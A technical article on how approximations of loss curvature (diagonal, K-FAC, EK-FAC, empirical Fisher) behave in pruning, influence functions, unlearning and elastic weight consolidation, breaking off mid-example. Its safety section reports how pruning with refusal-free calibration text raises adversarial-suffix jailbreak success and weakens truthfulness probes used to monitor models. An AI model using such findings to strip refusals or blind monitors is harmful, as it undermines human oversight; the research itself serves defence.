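# How cheap curvature approximations fail in AI safety tools

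## What curvature is and how it is approximated

A model's loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Training adjusts the model's weights (a modern language model has billions of them) until the loss is low. The curvature of the loss is the rate at which its slope changes as the weights change. Once training has finished, curvature determines which further changes to the weights leave the model's behaviour almost as it was, and which changes of the same size ruin it.

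Several tools in AI safety rely on curvature approximations. Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting weights, and curvature-based pruning starts with those of lowest saliency, the estimated rise in loss when a weight is deleted. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains a network on a new task while penalising changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for an old task. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if developers retrained it without one training example. Unlearning aims to remove the effect of some data, the forget set, without changing behaviour on other data, the retain set. A related method removes memorised text by deleting the parts of the weights that lie along directions of low curvature.

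A model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ second derivatives, one for every ordered pair of weights, and storing them at ordinary precision would take four million terabytes. Iterative solvers avoid the storage problem because they only need the product of the matrix with one vector at a time. But *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) notes that these solvers often take thousands of steps to give decent results. Most tools therefore use a smaller matrix in place of the real one, and this can change their results.

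### The second-order picture

Let θ be the list of all the weights and L(θ) the loss. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss along each weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j increases, so the diagonal entries describe single weights and the off-diagonal entries describe interactions between pairs.

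For a small change v to the weights, the second-order Taylor expansion combines the two:

L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀv + ½vᵀHv

The middle term multiplies each slope by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The last term adds up H_ij·v_i·v_j over every pair of weights i and j, then halves the total. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the last term gives the whole change in loss. Even a perfect matrix would leave two sources of error, because real networks rarely sit exactly at a minimum and the expansion holds only for small v.

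A symmetric matrix such as H has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, which it stretches without turning, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. A step of length one along an eigenvector adds half the eigenvalue to the loss. Directions with large eigenvalues are therefore sharp, meaning the loss bends strongly along them, and directions with eigenvalues near zero are flat.

Two weights are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose that a network at a minimum has the Hessian

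H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Raising both weights by one (1, 1) increases the loss by ½(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9. Raising the first and lowering the second by one (1, −1) increases it by ½(1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1) = 0.1. These moves lie along the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The two weights have largely the same effect, so lowering one can offset raising the other.

The diagonal approximation keeps one curvature number per weight and discards all interactions, which here means replacing each 0.9 with zero. Under this approximation, both moves raise the loss by 1.0, which is about half the true increase for the first move and ten times the true increase for the second. The approximation is exact when only one weight changes, since moving either weight by one raises the loss by 0.5 under both matrices. The error appears only when several weights move together, as they do in nearly every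 use of these tools.

### From the Hessian to the identity

The common approximations can be ordered, starting from the Hessian, so that each is easier to store or invert than the one before it but discards some information.

The first step down is to the Gauss-Newton matrix. A network turns weights into outputs, and the loss turns outputs into a number, so the loss can bend for two reasons: the loss function itself curves, or the network's outputs curve as the weights change. The Hessian splits accordingly:

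H = G + R, with G = average of JᵀSJ and R = average of Σₖ rₖ∇²uₖ

Here J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, uₖ is the k-th output, and rₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error, rₖ is the prediction error. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains if one treats the network as linear in its weights. With the usual losses, G never has a negative eigenvalue, which makes it much safer to invert.

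A network with two weights shows the effect of dropping R. Its output is w₁w₂, the target is 0, the loss is ½(w₁w₂)², and both weights are 1. The Hessian is [[1, 2], [2, 1]], with eigenvalues 3 and −1. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The loss curves downwards along the direction (1, −1), but its curvature under G is zero. If the target were 1, the prediction would be exact, so R would be zero and the two matrices would be equal.

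*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves a general bound on the gap between H and G. The bound shrinks with the prediction errors and reaches zero when the model fits every example. The gap also closes for very wide networks, which behave almost linearly around their starting weights. In networks built from piecewise-linear units such as the ReLU, R can be non-zero only between layers, just as H and G in the product example differ only off the diagonal. Researchers have long preferred G for training networks because it is stable, but Hong and colleagues caution that R may still carry information that matters for influence functions.

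G can also be computed in a second way. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients, with labels drawn from the model itself:

F = average over inputs of E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ], with y sampled from the model

The outer product of a gradient with itself is the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the i-th slope times the j-th. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) derives step by step that F equals G for squared error and for the cross-entropy loss that classifiers and language models use, because S does not depend on the label for those losses. One can therefore estimate G from ordinary gradients, without computing second derivatives.

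The block-diagonal approximation keeps interactions within a layer and sets those between layers to zero. The discarded entries for layers i and j are the average of JᵢᵀSJⱼ, and they are large when the two layers affect the outputs in similar ways. Inverting a matrix takes work proportional to the cube of its size, so splitting a network into ten equal layers cuts the work a hundredfold, and separate machines can handle different layers. The loss of accuracy depends on the network. If the two weights in the earlier example were in different layers, the block-diagonal approximation would make the same error as the diagonal one. Hong and colleagues cite analyses in which the discarded terms fade during training under cross-entropy loss, or become relatively small when the model has many output classes. Those analyses cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks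 may differ.

A single layer's block is still far too big. A layer with d inputs and m outputs has dm weights, and its block has (dm)² entries. The remedy in wide use is K-FAC, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed as a way to speed up training. It starts from the fact that the gradient for the weight joining input i to output j is a product aᵢgⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation arriving at the layer and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The block's entry for two weights is therefore an average over four factors, and K-FAC splits it in two:

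E[aᵢaᵢ′gⱼgⱼ′] ≈ E[aᵢaᵢ′] · E[gⱼgⱼ′]

All the averages on the right are entries of a d×d activation matrix A or an m×m gradient matrix B. The approximate block is their Kronecker product A⊗B, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole of B. Its inverse is A⁻¹⊗B⁻¹, so there is no need to write out the large product.

The split is valid if products of activations are statistically independent of products of gradients. A layer with a single weight shows how it can fail. Its curvature is the average of a²g², where a is the activation and g is the gradient. Suppose (a, g) is (2, 2) on half the examples and (0, 0) on the other half. Then a²g² is 16 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the true curvature is 8. If (a, g) is instead (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal chance, one factor is always zero and the true curvature is 0. In both cases a² and g² each average 2, so K-FAC gives 4. (Gradients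 for labels drawn from the model would take both signs and average to zero, but only their squares matter here.) In the first case, the neuron fires exactly when its output matters, and K-FAC gives half the true sensitivity to changes in the weight. In the second, the neuron fires only when its output makes no difference, and K-FAC assigns curvature to a weight that one could change freely.

Martens and Grosse call this step "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic set of assumptions would make it exact. They express the error through higher-order cumulants, which measure dependence among three or four variables beyond what pairwise correlations explain, and which are zero for jointly Gaussian variables. In a small digit classifier, the total error over the middle four layers was 2,894, against an upper bound of 4,135 computed from the cumulants, and the approximation still reproduced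 the coarse structure of the true matrix. Dangel and colleagues note that K-FAC is exact for a dataset of one example, and for a network with no nonlinear layers under squared error. These cases are useful for testing code but don't resemble a language model.

EK-FAC is a repair of K-FAC and stands one rung above it. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, start from the eigenvectors of A⊗B, which one gets by combining eigenvectors of A with eigenvectors of B. K-FAC takes each eigenvalue to be the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of B. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors and re-measures the eigenvalues from data, by projecting each example's gradient onto each eigenvector u and averaging the squares:

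s = E[(uᵀ∇L)²]

In the one-weight layer there is only one direction, so EK-FAC returns 8 and 0, the right answers. For larger layers, George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC is always at least as close to the true block as K-FAC, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. In the coordinates of the Kronecker eigenvectors, both methods ignore the true block's off-diagonal entries and so share that error, but EK-FAC gets every diagonal entry right, which K-FAC generally does not. The shared error remains because EK-FAC only re-measures lengths along the Kronecker eigenvectors, so it cannot recover true eigenvectors that lack a Kronecker structure.

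The diagonal is the next rung below K-FAC on the ladder. George and colleagues point out that the diagonal measures curvature correctly along the axes of the individual weights, but these may be far from the eigenvectors. K-FAC uses better axes but measures the curvature along them poorly. The ladder therefore does not strictly rank accuracy at this point. In the one-weight layer, the diagonal also gives 8 and 0, while K-FAC gives 4. K-FAC is usually worth using because it keeps interactions between weights, but no theorem guarantees that it beats the diagonal on a given network.

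The crudest approximation is the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally curved and so ignores curvature. With it, an EWC penalty becomes plain distance from the old weights, and an influence function becomes the dot product of two gradients.

The coarser approximations exist because they need less storage. The last column gives the storage needed for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, at four bytes per number.

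| Matrix | What this step discards | Numbers stored for a d×m layer | Example layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | nothing | (dm)², plus links to every other layer | over 1.1 petabytes |
| Gauss-Newton | the network's own curvature | the same | over 1.1 petabytes |
| Block-diagonal | links between layers | (dm)² | 1.1 petabytes |
| EK-FAC | interactions between Kronecker eigenvectors | d² + m² + dm | 201 megabytes |
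| K-FAC | the measured eigenvalues | d² + m² | 134 megabytes |
| Diagonal | all interactions between weights | dm | 67 megabytes |
| Identity | all curvature | none | none |

For a square layer, K-FAC takes only twice the memory of the diagonal. The ratio grows as the numbers of inputs and outputs move further apart, reaching a little over four for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. The difficulty of programming K-FAC is a bigger obstacle than memory. A diagonal takes a few lines of code, whereas Dangel and colleagues wrote their K-FAC tutorial partly because some of them had struggled to test their own implementations.

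### The empirical Fisher

At several levels of approximation, people also substitute the empirical Fisher for the Fisher matrix. The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the dataset instead of labels drawn from the model, which lets a programmer reuse the gradients from training. It is not a sampled estimate of the Fisher, although its name suggests that and the change looks harmless.

Squared error makes the difference plain. If f is the model's output and r the prediction error on an example, then

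Fisher = Σ ∇f∇fᵀ, empirical Fisher = Σ r²∇f∇fᵀ

When every error is 0.1, the empirical Fisher is a hundredth the size of the true Fisher. As the model approaches a perfect fit to its data, the empirical Fisher goes to zero, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. When the errors are uneven, the extra squared-error factor also changes the shape of the matrix, because the few examples the model still gets wrong dominate the sum.

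A good fit is not enough to make the two matrices agree, though defenders of the substitution often say it is. Kunstner and colleagues show that agreement needs two conditions: the model must be able to represent the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find it. Large networks that fit their training set almost perfectly do not meet the second condition. Nor is good accuracy evidence enough that a model meets the first. In Kunstner and colleagues' logistic-regression examples, the misspecified models classified at least 85% of points correctly and the well-specified one 73%, yet the empirical Fisher was a good approximation only for the well-specified model. James Martens had already made the general complaint in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), where he judged the empirical Fisher "considerably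 less useful" as a curvature matrix.

Methods built on the empirical Fisher often work in practice. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that it may help during training by damping noisy gradients, which has little to do with curvature. That benefit would not help a tool that needs the curvature itself. Saving compute is not a good reason to use the empirical Fisher either, since sampling one label from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of compute.

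It can be hard to tell which matrix a result is based on. Statisticians tend to use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, and some machine-learning papers call the empirical version "the Fisher". The original versions of EWC and K-FAC used the true Fisher, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that other programmers have re-implemented both with the empirical one. George and colleagues ran all their EK-FAC experiments with the empirical Fisher, although their theorem holds for either matrix.

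### Using the curvature and using its inverse

The effect of these errors depends on how a tool uses the matrix. EWC and the simplest form of pruning multiply by it, computing something like ½vᵀHv. This is half the sum of each eigenvalue times the squared length of v along its eigenvector. Sharp directions have large eigenvalues and dominate the sum, so a 50% error in a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the result.

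Influence functions multiply by the inverse. At a minimum, the gradients of the N training examples cancel out. Removing one example z upsets the balance by (1/N)∇L(z), and the weights shift until the slope is zero again. Under the quadratic approximation the shift Δθ satisfies H·Δθ = (1/N)∇L(z), so Δθ = (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(z). To find the effect on some output m, one multiplies by the gradient of m. Dropping the constant 1/N gives the usual formula:

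influence = ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The inverse divides by each eigenvalue, so the smallest ones now dominate. In the two-weight example, H⁻¹ turns (1, −1) into (10, −10) because the eigenvalue in that direction is 0.1. The diagonal approximation has ones on its diagonal, so its inverse leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The approximation and its inverse both scale every direction by 1. The true factors for H are 1.9 in the sharp direction and 0.1 in the flat one, so the approximation is off by 0.9 in both. For H⁻¹ the true factors are 0.53 and 10, so the error is about 0.5 in the sharp direction and 9 in the flat one.

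Estimates of the inverse are also worst in flat directions. Underestimating the eigenvalue 1.9 by 0.05 changes its inverse from 0.526 to 0.541, but underestimating the eigenvalue 0.1 by the same amount changes its inverse from 10 to 20. Real networks have many eigenvalues far smaller than 0.1, and an estimate from a limited sample of gradients sets many of them to exactly zero. Even for a small network trained on 8×8 images of digits, Hong and colleagues found that the Hessian was singular or nearly so, and they could not use its inverse to judge the approximations. Instead, they multiplied a vector by each approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and measured how far the result was from the original vector.

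A good approximation to the curvature matrix can have a bad inverse. George and colleagues note that EK-FAC is proven to approximate the matrix better than K-FAC does, but that this doesn't guarantee a more accurate product of the inverse and a gradient. Their theorem measures distance by summing squared errors, so an error that is small in absolute terms barely affects it, even if the error is large relative to a flat direction's eigenvalue. A poor approximation can also have a fairly good inverse. In Martens and Grosse's small digit classifier, zeroing the entries that link different layers gave a rather poor approximation to their Kronecker-factored matrix but a reasonably good one to its inverse, because most of the inverse's total magnitude was already in entries within layers.

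Some unlearning methods multiply by the curvature, and others multiply by its inverse. Removing memorised text instead involves ranking directions by curvature and deleting the flat ones, so it depends on ordering directions correctly at the flat end of the spectrum, where curvature is hardest to measure.

Any tool that inverts the matrix needs protection against eigenvalues near zero. Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting, which keeps the inverse from becoming very large in flat directions. With λ = 0.1, the vector (10, −10) in the two-weight example shrinks to (5, −5). Martens and Grosse describe damping as "non-optional" for methods like theirs, because it compensates for both the limits of the Taylor expansion and errors in the approximate matrix. A cut-off instead inverts only the eigenvalues above some threshold and ignores the directions below it. Hong and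 colleagues used a cut-off of 0.0001, reasoning that damping would have distorted the differences between the matrices they were comparing. They did not test how much their results depended on that threshold.

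## Pruning: choosing weights to delete one at a time

Curvature-based pruning needs a saliency for every weight, which is an estimate of how much the loss would rise if that weight were deleted. Measuring the rise directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and running the network on all its training data every time. Two papers from the early 1990s introduced formulas to use instead. The first formula uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, and the second uses the whole matrix. Researchers have repeatedly examined whether this difference matters.

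### The two formulas

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, started from the second-order expansion of the loss and made three assumptions. Training has converged, so the gradient term drops out. The change to the weights is small enough to ignore terms beyond the second. And weights do not interact, so deleting several costs the sum of what each would cost alone. Deleting weight k changes it by −w_k, where w_k is its value, which leaves

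saliency = ½H_kk w_k²

Computing all the diagonal entries H_kk takes about as much work as computing a gradient. Setting them all to the same number gives magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 2,578 weights that reads handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss far less than deleting the smallest weights first. The summed saliencies also predicted the rise in loss well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the true loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed the gap to higher-order terms and to the interactions between weights that the formula neglects. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no loss in performance.

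Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the third assumption. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the weights that remain. Among all changes v that set weight k to zero, it looks for the one that raises the loss least:

minimise ½vᵀHv subject to v_k = −w_k

The standard way to solve this is to add a multiplier μ for the constraint and set the derivative of ½vᵀHv + μ(v_k + w_k) to zero. That gives Hv = −μe_k, where e_k has a one in position k and zeros elsewhere, so v = −μH⁻¹e_k. The constraint then requires μ = w_k/[H⁻¹]_kk, and substituting back gives

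v = −(w_k/[H⁻¹]_kk) H⁻¹e_k, saliency = w_k²/(2[H⁻¹]_kk)

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_kk is 1/H_kk. Deleting a weight then leaves the others unchanged, and the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

The two-weight matrix from the previous section has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. If both weights equal one, Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the diagonal of the inverse, where each entry is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so it gives each weight a saliency of about 0.095. Its saliency is lower because its update raises the remaining weight by 0.9 when it deletes the other, while 0.5 is correct only if the remaining weight doesn't change.

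This can change which weight is deleted. If a third weight, also equal to one, has curvature 0.4 and no interactions with the other two, both formulas give it a saliency of 0.2. Optimal Brain Damage would delete it, while Optimal Brain Surgeon would delete one of the original pair, which would increase the loss half as much.

The better formula's saliencies can't be added together to predict how much the loss will rise when several weights are deleted. Deleting either weight in the pair raises the loss by 0.095, but deleting both raises it by 1.9. After the first deletion, the remaining weight has grown to 1.9 and no other weight can compensate for its removal, so deleting it raises the loss by ½ × 1.9², or about 1.8. The original saliencies sum to 0.19, which is further from the true increase than the diagonal's estimate of 1.0. Hassibi and Stork therefore recompute the inverse after every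 deletion. Doing that for each weight of a large network takes too much computation, so later methods delete many weights between updates, which leaves some of this error.

### Accuracy straight after pruning

Hassibi and Stork compared their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, with magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a function that returns one when exactly one of its two inputs is one. Each method deleted a different weight. After the Optimal Brain Surgeon update, the network still computed XOR perfectly. The other two pruned networks could not recover XOR even with retraining. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes chose correctly from other starting points, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. Hassibi and Stork do not report how many starting points they tried.

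Their larger experiments provide weaker evidence about the diagonal approximation because they did not compare Optimal Brain Surgeon with a diagonal method. On the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks based on logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon needed 14, 15 and 4 weights to match networks with 58, 39 and 39 weights that had been trained in the ordinary way with a penalty on large weights. In a network that converts text to speech, pruning and retraining cut the number of weights from 5,546 to 1,560 and reduced the test error from 5,259 to 4,701. Their more general evidence against the diagonal approximation is that every Hessian they examined was far from diagonal, with many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues reported that the method also improved generalisation on noisy classification problems.

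Pruning modern networks required an inverse that takes less compute. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, build one from the empirical Fisher by adding one gradient at a time and updating the inverse after each, much as Hassibi and Stork had done. For larger networks, they keep only blocks along the diagonal. They checked the method's loss predictions on three layers of ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 300,000 weights. As they moved each layer's weights towards 50% sparsity (half of them zero), the predicted loss stayed close to the actual loss.

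The WoodFisher paper did not run that check for the competing approximations, but it did compare accuracy after one-shot pruning, which deletes all the chosen weights without retraining. On ResNet-20, WoodFisher beat the best form of magnitude pruning by about 5 percentage points at 70% sparsity and 10 points at 80%. The diagonal Fisher did worse than magnitude pruning, which uses no curvature estimate, at every sparsity level above 30%, even though it used 16,000 examples and WoodFisher worked well with 1,000.

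Part of WoodFisher's lead over these two comes from adjusting the surviving weights, which neither of them does. K-FAC is a closer comparison because it also supplies an inverse. WoodFisher kept more accuracy than K-FAC on a small digit classifier when each method used 50,000 examples. The cleanest evidence about interactions between weights comes from varying only WoodFisher's block size, from 20 weights to 37,000, which is large enough to cover whole layers. Accuracy rose steadily as the blocks grew.

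The empirical Fisher did little harm here, despite the problems described in the previous section. Singh and Alistarh replaced it with an estimate that draws one label per input from the model, and one-shot accuracy on the larger ResNet-50 barely changed (69.2% against 69.3% at 60% sparsity, 48.4% against 48.7% at 70%). In small networks, they found that the empirical Fisher and the Hessian had similar structure and differed mainly in scale. An error of scale doesn't affect pruning, because doubling H doubles every saliency, which leaves their order unchanged, and the factor cancels out of the update. It would affect a tool that compares curvature with some other quantity, such as a penalty weight.

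### After retraining

In large image classifiers, retraining repairs most of the damage from wrong deletions, although Hassibi and Stork thought it "simply wishful thinking" that further training could repair many of them. Singh and Alistarh gradually pruned a ResNet-50 that started at 77.01% accuracy, retraining it between steps and afterwards. At 80% sparsity, accuracy was 76.76% with WoodFisher and 76.59% with magnitude pruning. At 98%, it was 65.55% and 64.28%. Five runs on a smaller network gave a statistically significant gap, so WoodFisher's advantage is real, but it is much smaller than before retraining.

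Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tested the assumption that a pruning method which preserves the loss better also produces a better network after retraining. They deleted more than 95% of the weights in three image classifiers, using magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage, a linear model of the loss that uses only the gradient, and a quadratic model that adds the diagonal curvature. They then fine-tuned each network by training it again with the original settings.

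On the residual network, magnitude pruning raised the loss by 2.23, while pruning with the quadratic model raised it by 1.22. After fine-tuning, both pruned networks had a validation error 0.2 percentage points above the unpruned network's. Across all runs, the rank correlation between the rise in loss straight after pruning and the final error was 0.67 for the smallest network, but 0.27 and 0.20 for the other two. In those two, the quadratic model no longer did better than magnitude pruning after one pass through the training data. The linear model did about as well as the quadratic one throughout, so the diagonal curvature added little to the gradient.

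The small-change assumption mattered more. Splitting the deletions into as many as 140 rounds, and recomputing the saliencies each time, drastically reduced the rise in loss. Laurent and colleagues did not test any method that keeps interactions between weights, so their results do not rule out a benefit from the full matrix. But the results weaken the usual argument for it, at least where retraining is practical.

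### Pruning language models layer by layer

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, and the popular pruning methods for language models leave it out. Damage from a bad deletion then stays in the model, so one might expect the choice of approximation to matter more. These methods also have a different target. They try to preserve the outputs of each layer on a small sample of text, known as the calibration text, and do not look at the model's loss at all. Ilin and Richtarik (2025), in *Thanos*, write the target as

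‖(Ŵ − W)X‖²

where W is the layer's weight matrix, Ŵ is the pruned version, and X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text. The expression adds up the squared changes in the layer's outputs.

This objective is much easier to work with than the full loss. It is exactly quadratic in the weights, so large deletions cause no Taylor error, and its gradient is zero at the original weights whether or not training has converged. Two of the three assumptions behind Optimal Brain Damage therefore hold. Each output depends only on its own row of weights, so rows do not interact, and all rows share the same Hessian, 2XXᵀ. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs in the previous section, that matrix takes 67 megabytes of memory, compared with 1.1 petabytes for the layer's full block. Computing it only requires running the model forwards on the text, without labels or gradients.

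In K-FAC terms, the layer-wise target keeps the activation matrix and replaces the gradient matrix with the identity. An error in one output then counts as much as an equal error in any other, even if later layers magnify the first and remove the second. So a pruned layer can reproduce the original layer's outputs fairly well and still harm the model.

Wanda (2023) scores each weight by |W_ij|·‖X_j‖, its size times the overall size of the input it multiplies. This is the square root of the Optimal Brain Damage saliency for the layer-wise target. SparseGPT (2023) uses the inverse of the full matrix and updates the remaining weights, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. Ilin and Richtarik's method, Thanos, chooses which weights to delete by Wanda's diagonal score. It uses the full matrix only to update the remaining weights, and it computes that update for several deletions at once.

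The comparison used Meta's Llama models, with the same 128 passages of web text to calibrate each method. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The 2:4 pattern deletes two of every four consecutive weights, and some Nvidia chips can use this pattern to run the model faster.

| Model and deletion | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda (diagonal) | SparseGPT (full) | Thanos (diagonal choice, full update) |
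|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 50% of weights | 5.47 | 16.03 | 6.92 | 7.02 | 6.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, 50% of weights | 3.32 | 5.36 | 4.22 | 4.25 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 1B, 50% of weights | 9.75 | 1,361.97 | 23.38 | 18.82 | 19.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, 50% of weights | 6.14 | 205.47 | 9.83 | 9.36 | 9.32 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2:4 pattern | 6.14 | 2,401.32 | 24.15 | 16.17 | 16.06 |
| Llama 3 70B, 2:4 pattern | 2.85 | 20.99 | 9.22 | 9.44 | 9.52 |
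| Llama 3 8B, 30% of columns | 6.14 | not reported | 167.57 | 82.19 | 64.43 |

Moving from magnitude pruning to the diagonal score gives by far the largest gain, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which inputs are large. The full matrix adds nothing on Llama 2 7B or on the 70B models shown here, where Wanda is slightly ahead. It helps on the smaller Llama 3 models, and most when the pattern forces a method to delete weights it scores as important. Deleting a whole column removes an input from every output, and without an update, the remaining weights aren't adjusted to compensate.

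Thanos chooses which weights to delete by the diagonal score and still roughly matches SparseGPT at 50% sparsity. The full matrix is therefore probably more useful for adjusting the remaining weights than for choosing which to delete. The comparison doesn't isolate the selection method, though, because Thanos also calculates its updates differently.

### Calibration text and safety

Every score of this kind depends on the calibration text. Suppose one input to a layer is non-zero only when the model is refusing a harmful request, and the text contains no such requests. Then ‖X_j‖ is zero, and Wanda gives every weight on that input a score of zero, however large the weight. Using the full matrix XXᵀ does not help, because its row and column for that input are also zero. With damping λ, the Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency is ½λw², which is close to zero for small λ. The exact Hessian of the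 layer-wise target would give the same answer, so the fault is in the data, not the approximation. Real inputs rarely serve a single behaviour, so the damage to refusals would probably be partial.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, isolated the effect of the calibration text. They deleted half the weights of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the same Wanda score with two different sets of calibration text. One set contained harmful requests followed by refusals. The other was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, with anything related to safety removed. They then tested the models on 100 held-out harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

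The choice of text mattered most when the attacker added an adversarial suffix, a string of characters designed to break refusals. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time on the unpruned Llama 2 model, 13% after pruning with the refusal text and 24% after pruning with the filtered text. On Llama 3 the rates were 1%, 4% and 13%. Without a suffix, the rates differed little (16%, 17% and 17% for Llama 2, and 1%, 1% and 4% for Llama 3), so an evaluation that used only plain requests would have missed most of the damage.

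These figures come from a small test, and the refusal text came from the same benchmark as the test requests, which probably makes the text look more effective than it is. Even so, the curvature approximation was identical in both conditions, so the gap between 13% and 24% must come from the text. The approximation matters as well. After magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, Llama 2 failed to refuse 60% of plain requests, compared with 17% after Wanda pruning with the filtered text. Some of those failures may reflect general damage to the model, since a garbled reply also lacks a refusal phrase. Chhabra and Khalili did not compare Wanda with a full-matrix method such as SparseGPT on the same text, which would be needed to find out whether interactions between weights protect refusals.

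Pruning can also weaken the tools people use to monitor a model. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell whether a statement was true. Deleting half the model's weights with Wanda made the classifiers less accurate on every set of statements. Trying to protect the layers where true and false statements were easiest to tell apart, by deleting fewer weights there and more from the rest, made accuracy worse. Fu and colleagues suggest that this removed important weights from the other layers, especially the early ones. A score that treats each layer separately cannot account for how much the middle layers depend on the early ones.

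The final method protects both groups of layers and adds questions and answers about common misconceptions to the calibration text. It detected false statements with 88% accuracy after half the weights were deleted. The method changes both where the deletions fall and the calibration text, so that figure alone does not show how much the text contributed.

The choice of data matters just as much when developers retrain a pruned model. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studied small language models pruned by removing whole layers, which does not involve scoring individual weights. Before pruning, the models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the model family, and afterward they refused 29% to 51%. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety data restored both kinds of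 refusal. Retraining on a different mixture, with no safety data, produced a model that refused only 6% of harmless prompts but answered half of the unsafe ones.

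## Elastic weight consolidation: protecting old behaviour with a diagonal Fisher

A network that learns a second task usually gets worse at the first, because training on the new data moves weights that the old task relied on. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to limit this "catastrophic forgetting" without keeping the old data. Like Optimal Brain Damage, EWC needs one curvature number per weight, but it uses that number to set how firmly to hold the weight in place. Errors in these numbers are harder to repair in EWC than in pruning, where developers can usually retrain on the original data.

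### The penalty and its Bayesian reading

While the network trains on the new task, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

L_EWC(θ) = L_new(θ) + (β/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ_old,ᵢ)²

Here θ_old holds the weights at the end of the old task, Fᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix on the old data, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights with a larger Fᵢᵢ.

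The Fisher matrix F suits this purpose because it measures how much a small change in the weights changes the model's outputs. A small weight change v moves the output distribution by about ½vᵀFv, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The Bayesian reading treats the weights as uncertain. The old data make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and the resulting distribution serves as the prior for the new task:

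log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's total loss. The second term is too complicated to store, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on θ_old. The Gaussian's precision matrix (inverse covariance) is the Fisher matrix times the number of old examples, N_old. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the penalty.

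Taken literally, this derivation also determines β. If L_new and F are both averages over examples, β should be N_old/N_new, or 1 for two tasks of equal size. In practice people tune β, and the best value depends heavily on how they compute F.

Keeping only the diagonal of F means assuming that the old data constrain each weight independently. Few researchers defend this assumption as accurate. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, criticise EWC for ignoring correlations between weights, but use a diagonal Fisher in their own method to save compute.

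### Tasks that depend on combinations of weights

Suppose the old task's output is w₁ + w₂, its target is 0 and its loss is half the squared error. Both weights are zero when the new task begins. Every entry of the Fisher matrix is 1, so the penalty using the full matrix is (β/2)(w₁ + w₂)². The new task's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂.

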